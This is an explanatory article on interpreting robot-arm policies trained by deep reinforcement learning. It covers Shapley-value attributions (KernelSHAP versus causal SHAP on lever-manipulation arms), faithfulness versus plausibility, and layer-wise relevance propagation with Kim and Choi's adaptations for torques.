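# Explaining robot-arm policies trained by deep reinforcement learning: reading features from the network and training for interpretability

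## How a robot arm learns a policy, and what it means to explain one

Deep reinforcement learning (deep RL) trains a neural network by trial and error. The network controls something, a numerical reward scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the network so that it gets more reward. On a robot arm, the trained network is the arm's policy, the function that turns what the robot senses into its next action. Engineers write the reward and choose the algorithm, but the policy itself comes from training and is stored as weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Looking at the weights does not reveal why the arm swung left, for example. Researchers try to explain these policies either by studying the finished network or by training one that is easier to understand from the start.

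### One arm reaching for a target

In a simple reaching task, the arm must move its gripper to a target. *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018) describes a version for a simulated Fetch arm, which has seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. At each step the policy receives an observation containing the position and velocity of the gripper and of its fingers, plus three numbers for the target's position. It outputs an action of four numbers, three for the gripper's movement and one for opening or closing the fingers. The simulator then moves the arm and returns a new observation, 25 times per simulated second. The reward is 0 while the gripper is within 5 cm of the target and −1 otherwise, so the total reward is minus the number of steps spent outside that range. In the variant that *CEIP* (2022) uses, an attempt lasts 40 steps and a perfect policy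 gets a total reward of about −10.

A value function estimates how much reward is still to come. Write $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$, and let the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, make later rewards count for less. For a policy $\pi$, the value of a state $s$, the value of taking action $a$ there, and the advantage of that action are

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma^{\,i-t}r_i \,\Big|\, s_t=s\Big],\qquad Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma^{\,i-t}r_i \,\Big|\, s_t=s,\,a_t=a\Big],\qquad A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s).$$

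If $\gamma = 1$, the policy is good, and the gripper is ten steps from the target, the state's value is about −10. A move directly away from the target wastes one step and takes another to undo, so its $Q$ is about −12 and its advantage is about −2.

Actor-critic methods train two networks together. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates $V$ or $Q$. The training algorithm uses the critic's estimates to make better-than-expected actions more likely. After training, only the actor controls the arm.

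*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which runs the current policy to gather experience, estimates each action's advantage, and shifts probability towards the actions that worked well. A clip removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than about 20% in one round. On seven simulated control tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with the clip and −0.39 without it.

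*Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) introduced Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG). DDPG's actor outputs one exact action, whereas PPO's actor outputs the centre of a bell curve. Adding random noise to this exact action during training makes the arm try alternatives. DDPG keeps old experience in a replay buffer and reuses it after the policy has changed. It improves the actor by computing which small change to each action number would raise the critic's $Q$.

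An explanation of the critic may not show how the actor chooses its actions, because the two networks can receive different inputs. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) used DDPG to train a simulated Fetch arm to push, slide and pick up objects, then ran the policies on a physical arm. To make that transfer easier, they gave several velocity readings to the critic but not to the actor. An explanation of that critic could therefore attribute a decision to the object's velocity, even though the actor didn't receive that reading.

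Plappert and colleagues trained on reaching for 4.75 million steps, which is about 53 hours of arm time at 25 steps a second. They warn against drawing conclusions from this task alone, because it is so easy that partly broken code sometimes learns it. The same caution seems right for an explanation method demonstrated only on reaching.

### Why an arm is harder to explain than an image classifier

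Saulières (2026) notes in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that several explanation methods now used in reinforcement learning come from work on classifiers. A classifier takes one photograph and outputs a score for each label. Listing the pixels that raised the "cat" score can be enough to explain that label.

An arm policy has several outputs, and in the reaching task each lies between −1 and 1, with the sign giving the direction of movement. An output of −0.8 along one axis means a fast movement in the negative direction. An input that lowers an output therefore shifts the movement toward the negative direction, and shouldn't be read as evidence against an action. The same input can also raise one output and lower another. A single importance score per input loses this information. Some summaries take absolute values so that positive and negative contributions don't cancel,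 but this also loses the direction.

The readings also overlap. When a Fetch task involves an object, the observation includes the gripper's position, the object's position, and the difference between them, which is the object's position relative to the gripper. A network could compute the same movement from the relative position alone or by subtracting the absolute ones, and the arm's behaviour would not show which it did. This overlap complicates the use of Shapley values, which divide credit among inputs by averaging over combinations of them. A researcher who changes one of the three readings and holds the others fixed also creates an observation that no real scene could produce, so the network's response may mean little.

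Many arms combine a camera with proprioception, the robot's readings of its own body, such as joint angles and velocities. The importance of these inputs is hard to compare on one scale, because an image has thousands of pixels that mean little individually, while proprioception has a handful of numbers that each have a definite meaning. A similar difficulty arises inside the network. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) cites a study by Grant and colleagues of five large robot models, which found that the models interleave separate chunks of vision, language and proprioception. Averaging the activations (the numbers a layer produces) across those chunks destroyed information that the action depended on, even though the average scored well on the usual measure of reconstruction.

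Unlike a classifier's answer, which has no effect on the next photograph, a robot arm's action changes the observations that follow. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) points out that small internal changes can lead to different trajectories, contacts or failures, and that a changed action alone does not show whether an effect is meaningful or just noise. Finding out requires running the arm many more times, which takes a lot of work. A good explanation of one action may therefore not explain a failure that built up over fifty slightly wrong actions.

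### Four questions an explanation can answer

Suppose an arm swings wide around an empty patch of table before it reaches the target. Someone who asks for an explanation could want any of four things.

Someone who asks why a robot arm swings around a patch where an obstacle stood during training could be asking one of four questions. The first is which inputs mattered. An attribution scores each input's contribution to the output, and might credit the target's sideways position for most of the swing. The second is what the network represents. A probe, a small model that tries to predict a known property from the network's activations, might recover the obstacle's location. The third is which of those representations drive the action. To find out, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by ablation (switching off a unit or feature) to see whether the swing disappears. The fourth is why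 the whole behaviour makes sense, and the answer would involve the obstacle, the reward and the habit left over from training.

These answers do not substitute for one another. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, complain that importance maps mark an input as important without indicating why. A network can also represent something without using it. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that probes could recover grounding, the link between the instruction and the scene, with over 99% accuracy in models that still acted wrongly. The paper attributes the fault to a later part of the network, which produces the action, so a probe alone would have missed it.

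Explanations also differ in how much behaviour they cover. Saulières reviews over 250 papers and sorts methods by whether they explain a single action, a sequence of interactions or the entire policy. For an arm, explaining sequences is more important than it may sound, because people mostly care about a grasp or a collision, and either may take dozens of actions.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

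An explanation of a network can be convincing and still be wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. They wrote about language-processing systems, but the distinction doesn't depend on language, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still builds on it.

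Jacovi and Goldberg invent an example in which a system answers questions and highlights the words that supposedly led to each answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users soon trust the nicer-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. So neither users' approval nor an improvement in their work measures faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of that measurement entirely, because anyone able to judge whether an explanation matches the network would already understand the network.

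Human expectation is a poor guide to whether an explanation is correct, but people are strongly tempted to rely on it with robot arms. A saliency map, an attribution drawn over a camera image, looks right when it highlights the object, because that is where a person would look. Expectation is an even worse guide when the arm learns by trial and error, because it may settle on a method that nobody had in mind. Andrychowicz and colleagues locked the gripper's fingers so that the arm would push a box, and the arm learned a mixture of pushing and rolling. A person who expected pushing would probably prefer an explanation in terms of pushing, even though the arm also rolled the box.

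Erasure tests are a more objective check. The tester removes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and expects the decision to change, or removes the lowest-ranked ones and expects it not to. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes the usual version for RL, in which the tester removes the supposedly critical features or moments and measures how far the agent's performance falls. Jacovi and Goldberg note that explanations of this kind assume that parts of the input contribute independently, which they do not endorse. The Fetch readings violate this assumption. If the tester erases the object's relative position, the two absolute positions still contain the same information, so a small change in behaviour would not prove that the network had ignored the erased reading.

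A cruder check, replacing the trained weights with random ones, identifies some methods that do not explain the network at all. If a method's output stays the same after the replacement, the method cannot be describing what the network learned.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against judging explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful. Any explanation simpler than the network leaves something out, so there will always be inputs where it doesn't match the network's behavior. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is for a given task or region of inputs. This suits robot arms because an explanation that holds while the gripper moves through empty space could easily fail at the moment of contact.

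A post hoc explanation comes after training and leaves the policy unchanged. In interpretability-aware training, designers choose the architecture, the training objective or the class of policy to make the result easier to understand. Whether a method is post hoc can depend on which policy controls the arm. A decision tree fitted to a neural network's behaviour is a post hoc explanation as long as the network stays in control, and it can be wrong wherever the two disagree. If the tree controls the arm instead, it is the policy itself, so this mismatch cannot arise, though the tree may perform worse or grow too large to follow. Among the works on interpretable policies in Saulières's survey, 54 learn a readable policy directly and 34 fit a readable imitation of an opaque one.

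Jacovi and Goldberg warn against assuming that a model built to be interpretable will give faithful explanations, and they seem right to. Researchers once treated attention, a mechanism that weights parts of the input, as inherently interpretable, but later studies cast doubt on whether the weights reflected the model's reasoning. Even if a network has a readable component, researchers still need to test whether the action depends on it.

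### From small networks to vision-language-action models

The policies in the RL papers above are small. Schulman and colleagues used two hidden layers of 64 units each. With the reaching task's 13 inputs and 4 outputs, such a network would have about 5,300 weights. A researcher could switch off each of its 128 hidden units in turn in an afternoon of simulation.

Much of the interest has moved to vision-language-action models (VLAs), policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. A VLA is many thousands of times larger than a typical arm policy trained by deep reinforcement learning, and one model may handle many tasks. Its builders usually start with a network already trained on images and text, then use imitation learning to train it to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations, without a reward.

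RL is increasingly applied after imitation learning. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) surveys many schemes for tuning VLAs this way. *EXPO-FT* (2026) does such tuning with relatively little robot experience, and *Generalists Act, Specialists Intervene* (2026) has RL-trained specialists take over at selected stages of a VLA's task. "Trained by RL" can therefore now describe either a small network that learned everything from its reward or a large one that learned most of its behaviour from demonstrations and some corrections from a reward.

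Findings about small RL policies may not apply to vision-language-action models (VLAs), or vice versa. A small RL policy often takes named quantities as input, so an attribution over its inputs is at least readable, while a VLA takes image fragments and words. Actor-critic training also produces a critic, whose estimate of expected reward researchers can examine, while plain imitation learning produces no such estimate.

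An RL policy also practises on the situations that its own mistakes produce, whereas a policy trained on demonstrations mostly sees the situations that a competent demonstrator got into. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports that, as a result, small errors compound over a long task, and VLAs with remarkable benchmark scores fail badly when someone moves the camera or changes the robot's starting position. An explanation checked only on scenes like the demonstrations may be of little use for understanding the network in the scenes where it fails.

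Some RL tuning schemes keep the imitation-trained policy and train a small extra network to edit its actions, so studying the large network alone would miss part of what moves the arm. Even two VLAs are hard to compare. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* acknowledges that its method, sparse autoencoders (networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few learned features), gives each model a separate set of features, with no ready way to match one model's set to another's. Researchers would need to test whether a result about a 5,300-weight reaching policy holds for a VLA, and vice versa.

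### The kinds of evidence

The studies of robot policies offer evidence of quite different strengths:

- Attributions and saliency maps can show which sensor readings or image regions an action is sensitive to. They leave open what the network made of them.
- Probes can show that information about some property is present in the network's activity. Presence is compatible with the policy never using it.
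- Ablation and steering (changing an internal feature while the policy runs) can show that behaviour depends on a feature, provided that the change does not simply break the network.
- Erasure and other behavioural tests can show whether an explanation predicts what the arm does under changed conditions, which is the nearest thing to a direct check on faithfulness.
- User studies can show whether an explanation helps people predict, correct or trust an arm appropriately. They measure usefulness and plausibility.
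- Policies built or trained to be readable can show how much performance, if any, the readability costs on a given task.

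## Crediting each sensor reading with Shapley values

Shapley values divide the credit for an arm's action among the sensor readings used to choose it. Lloyd Shapley devised them in the early 1950s for games in which several players earn a payoff together. For a policy, the readings are the players, and the payoff is one number in the action, such as the commanded movement of the elbow. An action with four numbers therefore has four sets of credits at every time step.

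### The formula

The credit for reading $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ readings, and $S$ is any group of them that leaves out reading $i$. The term $v(S)$ is the policy's output when it has only the readings in $S$, so the bracket is the change in output from adding reading $i$ to $S$. This change depends on which readings $S$ already contains, so the formula averages it over every such $S$.

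The fraction is the weight of each group $S$ in that average. It equals the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when the readings are revealed one at a time in a random order. With three readings, the empty group has a weight of 1/3, each group of one has 1/6, and the group of two has 1/3.

The credits add up to the actual output minus the output with no readings, which researchers usually take to be the policy's average output. If the elbow command is −0.8 and its average is −0.1, the credits add up to −0.7. A reading that never changes the output gets zero credit. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that among methods that explain an output as a sum of credits, only Shapley values meet a short list of requirements like these. But the proof assumes $v$ is already defined, and for a neural network researchers have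 to choose the definition.

### Filling in a missing reading

A network with 20 inputs needs 20 numbers every time it runs, so none can be left out. Setting an input to zero doesn't remove it, because a joint angle of zero is a specific pose. *ReShap* (2026), which uses Shapley values to build a readable substitute for a policy, also notes that a trained policy is generally undefined for partial inputs and that naive masking can create states unlike any in training. Training a separate network for every group of readings would avoid the problem, but 20 readings form over a million groups, and the results would describe the new networks rather than the one that needs explaining.

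Lundberg and Lee's approach, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), defines $v(S)$ as the network's expected output given the readings in $S$. To calculate that exactly, a researcher would have to know how the missing readings depend on the known ones. Their KernelSHAP method usually avoids this by assuming that they don't:

1. Choose a group $S$ of readings to keep at their current values.
2. Take the other readings from a recorded state in a background dataset, run the network on the mixture, and average the output over many background states.
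3. Repeat for many groups, then fit a weighted linear regression that predicts the output from which readings were present. Its coefficients are the estimated Shapley values.

With $K$ background states $b^{(1)},\dots,b^{(K)}$ and a network $f$, the second step computes

$$v(S)\approx\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\big(x_S,\;b^{(k)}_{\bar S}\big),$$

where $\bar S$ is the set of missing readings. The regression gives each group the weight $(n-1)\big/\big[\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)\big]$. With eight readings, a group of one or of seven gets 0.125 and a group of four gets 0.00625, because the groups that isolate a single reading reveal most about it.

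Deep SHAP is a faster way to approximate Shapley values for neural networks. It passes credit backwards through the layers, much as relevance propagation does. It also treats the inputs as independent.

A robot arm's sensor readings are not independent, as the overlapping Fetch readings show. If KernelSHAP keeps the current joint angles but takes the distance between gripper and lever from another moment, the combined readings describe a state the arm couldn't be in. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that KernelSHAP's independence assumption may give very wrong explanations even when the model is linear.

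### Twenty readings and a real lever

Remman and Lekkas (2021), in *Robotic Lever Manipulation using Hindsight Experience Replay and Shapley Additive Explanations*, tried SHAP on a physical arm, a small OpenMANIPULATOR-X with four joints and a gripper. The arm had to turn a lever from a random starting angle to a random goal angle. They trained the policy with DDPG and hindsight experience replay. This technique stores each attempt again with an outcome it reached as the goal, so the network also learns from failures. The reward was 0 when the lever was within 0.025 radians (about 1.4°) of the goal and −1 otherwise. Training took 1,500 episodes in a fast simulator and 300 in a more accurate one, with none on the real arm.

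The policy received 20 readings: the joints' angles and velocities, the position of the lever's base, the distance from the gripper to that base, and the lever's current and goal angles. It output four numbers, three for relative joint movements and one for opening or closing the gripper. Remman and Lekkas locked the joint that rotates the whole arm, since simple trigonometry gives its angle.

Remman and Lekkas then ran five test episodes on the real arm. In three, the arm pushed the lever too far, and in one of those it then grasped the lever's base by mistake. They used four of the five episodes as the background data for Deep SHAP and explained the remaining one, plotting the credits for each action over the whole episode. Saulières describes explaining a whole episode, rather than a single decision, as the usual way to apply SHAP to a policy.

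The lever's current and goal angles ranked highest, followed by the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever's base. The joint angles got little credit, even though three of the four actions move those joints. Remman and Lekkas suspected that the independence assumption caused this, since the joint angles and the distances are correlated. But the low credit could equally be correct, because the distances already locate the gripper relative to the lever and the network may have learned to rely on them.

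The background data created another problem, separate from correlation. The lever and the arm were fixed to the same wooden plate, so the position of the lever's base was identical in all five real episodes. Swapping that reading for its background value changes nothing, so its credit is zero however heavily the network depends on it. In simulation, the lever's position had varied between episodes, so the reading was useful to the network there. A Shapley value measures the effect of a reading's difference from the background, which is narrower than "importance" suggests.

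Remman and Lekkas judged the ranking by whether it matched intuition. They admitted that, apart from the ranking, the plots gave them little reason to trust the policy's decisions more or less.

### A joint angle, a distance and two answers

A simple example shows how correlation between readings affects their credits. Suppose an arm has one joint, whose angle $q$ determines the distance $d$ from gripper to lever, with units chosen so that $d=q$. The policy receives both readings but ignores $q$ and outputs $2d$. Both readings average 0, and both are 1 at the moment we want to explain.

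Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, proposed a different way to fill in missing readings, which became known as causal SHAP. It defines

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\big],$$

where $do$ means setting the readings in $S$ to their current values and letting the physical consequences follow. Setting the joint angle to 1 moves the gripper, which makes the distance 1 as well. KernelSHAP would leave the distance at its background average. The two methods assign these outputs to the four groups:

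| Readings available | $v$ in KernelSHAP | $v$ in causal SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $q$ only | 0 | 2 |
| $d$ only | 2 | 2 |
| both | 2 | 2 |

With two readings there are two possible orders, each with weight ½. KernelSHAP's credits are

$$\phi_q=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(2-2)=0,\qquad \phi_d=\tfrac12(2-0)+\tfrac12(2-0)=2,$$

and causal SHAP's are

$$\phi_q=\tfrac12(2-0)+\tfrac12(2-2)=1,\qquad \phi_d=\tfrac12(2-0)+\tfrac12(2-2)=1.$$

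Causal SHAP gives half the credit to a reading the network never uses. Heskes and colleagues also describe an asymmetric variant that uses only orders in which causes precede effects. In this example, it would give $q$ the full 2 and $d$ nothing.

Heskes and colleagues want to explain a prediction through causes in the world. In their example, the season affects the temperature, which affects bicycle rentals. A day at 13°C is warm for winter and cool for autumn, and they think a good explanation should reflect that even if the model uses only temperature. They contrast this with the view of Janzing and colleagues, who distinguish a model's inputs from the features of the world and conclude that an explanation of the algorithm should assume that setting one input doesn't change the others. The latter approach gives the credits that KernelSHAP estimates, also called marginal Shapley values.

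Janzing and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument on faithfulness. But causal SHAP fits better when an engineer wants to know how the action would have changed if a joint angle had been different and the gripper had moved with it, because that is a causal question.

However, KernelSHAP also has a problem with correlated readings. Since $d=q$ on the real arm, a network that outputs $5q-3d$ behaves exactly like the original in every situation the arm can reach, and training on that arm gives no reason to prefer either network. For the new network, KernelSHAP credits $q$ with 5 and $d$ with −3. Those numbers correctly describe its weights, but the opposing effects they suggest would change the arm's behaviour only if the joint-angle and distance readings differed, which can't happen unless a sensor fails.

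Aas and colleagues extend KernelSHAP to fill in missing readings with values that are plausible given the known ones. This avoids combinations of readings that the arm can't produce. In the example, the method gives each reading a credit of 1 for both networks, so we can't tell from the credits which reading either network uses.

Reporting direct and indirect effects separately, as Heskes and colleagues do, partly solves the problem. The credit for $q$ then appears as 0 direct and 1 indirect, so a reader can see that the network doesn't use it, although $d$ still gets 1 rather than 2. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) makes a similar split. Aas and colleagues also suggest adding up the credits of dependent readings and explaining the output by groups. In the example, $q$ and $d$ together get 2 under every method. The group total doesn't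 separate the two readings, but for many purposes it is enough to know that the arm's position mattered.

### Eight readings and an assumed causal order

In *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021) returned to the lever to compare KernelSHAP with causal SHAP. They trained another policy in much the same way but reduced its inputs to eight, mainly to make the credits easier to read. The inputs were three joint angles, the gap between the gripper's fingers, the horizontal and vertical distances from gripper to lever, and the lever's current and target angles. They recorded 15 episodes on the real arm, chose three moments from two of them, and used the other 13 as background data.

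Causal SHAP requires researchers to specify the causal order of the readings, because it doesn't discover that order itself. Here, the researchers' order ran from the target angle to the joint angles, then to the finger gap and the two distances, and finally to the lever's current angle. They assumed no hidden common causes.

In the pushing event, the arm pushed the lever with its gripper closed. For the joint movements, both methods gave the finger gap the least credit and ranked the lever's current angle among the most important readings. They disagreed about the arm's position, with Causal SHAP giving more credit to the joint angles and KernelSHAP giving more to the distances. For the gripper command, all but one of the credits were negative. A negative output closes the gripper, so nearly every reading contributed to keeping it closed.

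The grasping event was the time step at which the gripper took hold of the lever. At that step, the finger gap was no longer the least important reading. KernelSHAP gave the most credit to the lever's current angle, while causal SHAP gave that reading the least overall. Remman and colleagues found the low credit curious, since an arm needs to know where a lever is to grasp it. The joints still generally got more credit from causal SHAP than from KernelSHAP, but one joint angle got about the same from both methods, and another got more from KernelSHAP for the wrist movement.

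The two methods differed most clearly in the pulling event, just after the grasp. The two distances accounted for over half of KernelSHAP's total credit for the shoulder, the elbow and the gripper, whereas causal SHAP again gave more credit to the joints.

Remman and colleagues acknowledge two flaws in their causal order. The target angle causes none of the other readings, but the software requires every reading to have a place in the order, so they put it first and hoped the method would find no indirect effect. The target angle's credit was roughly the same under both methods, which suggests that it found none. The software also couldn't let two readings affect a third without one affecting the other, so the order makes the joint angles a cause of the finger gap, which isn't necessarily true.

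The causal order also seems wrong for the moment of grasping. It makes the joint angles a cause of the lever's angle, which is reasonable once the arm is moving the lever. At the grasp, the arm had not yet moved the lever, so the lever's angle came from the random start of the episode. Remman and colleagues think causal SHAP passed some of the lever angle's credit to readings earlier in the order. If so, the strange result came from using the same causal order before and after the arm started moving the lever.

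They conclude that causal SHAP can give explanations that agree better with human intuition. It did so for the joint angles, but they attribute the extra credit to having placed those angles near the top of the causal order. They also argue that it is hard to control joints without knowing where they are. This shows that information about the arm's position is useful, but it doesn't show that this network took it from the joint angles. As in the small example, causal SHAP could have credited the joint angles even if the network had ignored them. Because the causal order already reflected intuition, agreement with intuition doesn't prove that the explanation is faithful.

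### Shapley values on arms since 2025

Brian Campana's master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Tasks* (2024), reports from experiments in several robotic environments that Shapley explanations often need a lot of extra analysis before they clarify a policy's logic. Campana also found that important readings rank high long before training reaches the best policy. A sensible ranking is therefore weak evidence that a policy is good.

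Later work explains a wider range of outputs. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) covers an agent's behaviour, its outcomes and its predictions of future reward. The framework doesn't focus on arms, but for an arm the corresponding payoffs would be the movement command, the total reward and the critic's estimate. A sensor reading could matter a lot for one of these and hardly at all for another. Both this paper and *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cite the causal lever study.

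Shapley values can also credit training choices instead of sensor readings. Kong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters*, trained 9,600 policies for simulated pendulums and walking robots and used SHAP to credit the choice of algorithm and settings such as the learning rate. These credits help explain why some policies transfer badly between simulators, but not why a robot made a particular movement.

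*Explainable Neural Inverse Kinematics for Obstacle-Aware Robotic Manipulation* (2025) studies a robot arm, but not an RL policy. It applies KernelSHAP to networks that calculate the joint angles needed to put the gripper in a desired pose, and measures how much each part of the pose influences each joint. The pose's orientation is given as a quaternion, four numbers whose squares must add up to 1. Replacing one of them with a background value usually breaks that rule, so the correlation problem arises even within a single reading.

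*IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) uses the success of the whole task as the payoff, rather than a single action. It studies OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA trained by imitation rather than RL, on 30 simulated tasks. Kim and Park divided one successful run of each task into three to six phases, with a new phase starting wherever the arm's actions changed markedly. Each player is one input during one phase, where the inputs are the external camera, the wrist camera, proprioception and the written instruction. To remove a player, they replaced that input during that phase with an average image, an average body state or an empty instruction. They then reran the policy from the start and recorded whether it succeeded.

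Because the simulation continues after each replacement, the credits include the later consequences of an early mistake, which the lever studies could not capture. This takes considerable computation. Kim and Park sampled 128 random orders of the players, so a task with five phases, which has 20 players, needs 2,688 simulated runs. Trying every group of players would need over a million.

In 25 of the 30 tasks, the most important input changed at least once between neighbouring phases, which a single ranking for the whole episode would hide. In one set of tasks, the instruction mattered most early on, and the wrist camera and proprioception became more important later.

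Kim and Park also tested their rankings by replacing the top-ranked players and measuring the loss of success. On a summary score where higher is better, their Shapley ranking got 0.810, compared with 0.670 for a ranking based on immediate changes in the action and 0.278 for a random one. A ranking based on replacing one player at a time got 0.780, which was not clearly different from the Shapley result. The Shapley ranking did better in the reverse test, which restores only the top-ranked players, but every method scored low there (0.104 at best).

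They also report that some later inputs became about 3.3 times as valuable when an earlier input was missing. They had selected these pairs because the later input contributed more without the earlier one, so an increase was guaranteed and only its size is informative. When they retested some of the strongest pairs on fresh samples, the effect persisted on average but was inconsistent across pairs.

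The credits still depend on the choice of replacement. When Kim and Park used grey, blurred or noisy images instead of average ones, the rank correlations between the credits ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. They therefore advise relying on the ranking more than on the exact values. Replacing proprioception with an average body state also creates a version of the lever problem, because the cameras show the arm in one position while the body readings put it in another. A drop in success could come from the missing information or from this contradiction.

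## Tracing an action back through the network's layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains an action by working backwards through the network. It starts from one output, such as a torque (turning force) of 6 at the elbow, and divides that number among the units in the layer before. It then divides each unit's share among the inputs to that unit, and continues down to the camera pixels and joint readings. The share that reaches a pixel or reading is its relevance. LRP needs one forward pass and one backward pass, whereas KernelSHAP runs the network on many mixed observations. A researcher can therefore easily repeat LRP at every step of a movement.

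Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for image classifiers in 2015. *Enhancing Explainability of Deep Reinforcement Learning through Selective Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Huber, Schiller and André, 2019) applied it to agents that play Atari games from the screen.

### Dividing up one torque

Take a network with two readings, the distance to the target ($x_1=2$) and the velocity of a joint ($x_2=1$). It has two hidden units and outputs one torque:

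$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2)=3,\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2)=1,\qquad \tau=h_1+3h_2=6.$$

Write $z_{ij}=x_iw_{ij}$ for the contribution of input $i$ to unit $j$, where $w_{ij}$ is the weight between them. The basic LRP rule divides each unit's relevance in proportion to these contributions:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\,R_j.$$

1. The two hidden units each contributed 3 to the torque, so each gets a relevance of 3.
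2. Unit $h_1$ received 2 from the distance and 1 from the velocity, so it passes back 2 and 1.
3. Unit $h_2$ received 2 from the distance and −1 from the velocity, a total of 1. It passes back $\tfrac{2}{1}\times3=6$ and $\tfrac{-1}{1}\times3=-3$.

The distance receives 8 and the velocity −2, which add up to the torque of 6. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) note that in simple networks like this one, the basic rule is equivalent to multiplying each input by its gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that input. Here the gradients are 4 for the distance and −2 for the velocity.

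The basic rule tends to give noisy maps on images, and dividing by a total close to zero can produce very large shares. The z-plus rule keeps only the positive contributions:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+}\,R_j,\qquad z_{ij}^+=x_i\max(0,w_{ij}).$$

Unit $h_2$ now passes its whole 3 to the distance, so the totals are 5 for the distance and 1 for the velocity, which still add up to 6. But the velocity's score is now positive, even though a higher velocity lowers the torque in this network. An engineer therefore can't tell from a z-plus score which way a reading pushed the arm.

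Deep Taylor decomposition, introduced in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015), provides a justification for the z-plus rule. For each unit, the method finds a root point, which is a nearby set of input values at which the unit's output would just reach zero, and credits each input for its part in the change from that point. Unit $h_2$ would reach zero if the distance fell from 2 to 1 and the velocity stayed at 1, so the distance gets all the credit. This derivation assumes that the inputs and the output are not negative.

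Guided backpropagation starts from the gradient instead. It passes the gradient back through the hidden units and sets it to zero wherever a unit was inactive or the gradient is negative, which produces cleaner pictures.

### Two repairs for robot arms

In *Explaining the Decisions of Deep Policy Networks for Robotic Manipulations*, Kim and Choi (2023) adapted these methods to robot arms. Engineers can make pixel values and class scores positive, but joint angles, velocities and torques vary around zero.

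Suppose a hidden unit contributes +3 to the shoulder torque and −3 to the elbow torque, and nothing else contributes to either. The unit gets a relevance of 3 from the shoulder and −3 from the elbow, for a total of 0. A unit that does nothing would also get 0, but switching this one off would remove both torques. A negative torque also undermines the deep Taylor derivation, because the root point may not exist.

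Kim and Choi's first repair treats a negative torque as positive and flips the signs of the weights leading into it. The elbow then passes back +3, and the unit's total is 6. The repaired rule explains the size of each torque but not its direction. A unit that opposed a joint's final torque also gets no relevance from that joint.

They treat negative inputs similarly. If a joint angle is −0.5 and its weight is −2, its contribution is +1, but the z-plus rule excludes it because the weight is negative. Flipping both signs makes the weight positive without changing the contribution, so the rule includes it. For the input layer, this amounts to replacing $z_{ij}^+$ with $\max(0,\,x_iw_{ij})$.

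The second repair weights each torque by how far it moves the end of the arm. The combined relevance of input $i$ is

$$R_i=\sum_j\alpha_jR_i^{(j)},\qquad \alpha_j\propto\frac{\Delta p_j}{\tau_j},$$

where $R_i^{(j)}$ is the input's relevance to torque $\tau_j$, and $\Delta p_j$ is how far the end of the arm would move if only joint $j$ applied its torque. If a given torque moves the gripper five times as far from the shoulder as from the wrist, the shoulder's relevance counts five times as much. Without a model of the arm's physics, Kim and Choi set every $\alpha_j$ to 1.

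This weighting makes sense for explaining where the gripper goes, but it is less suitable for explaining how the gripper turns, because a wrist joint can rotate a peg into line with a hole while hardly moving the end of the arm.

### Four tasks, from reaching to opening a door

Kim and Choi studied policies trained by guided policy search, which combines reinforcement learning and supervised learning. For each of a few starting conditions, an optimiser uses the arm's joint configuration, but not the camera, to find a good trajectory. The network then learns to reproduce those trajectories from camera images and joint readings. The task's objective shapes the trajectories, but because the network copies them, its training is closer to imitation learning than PPO or DDPG is.

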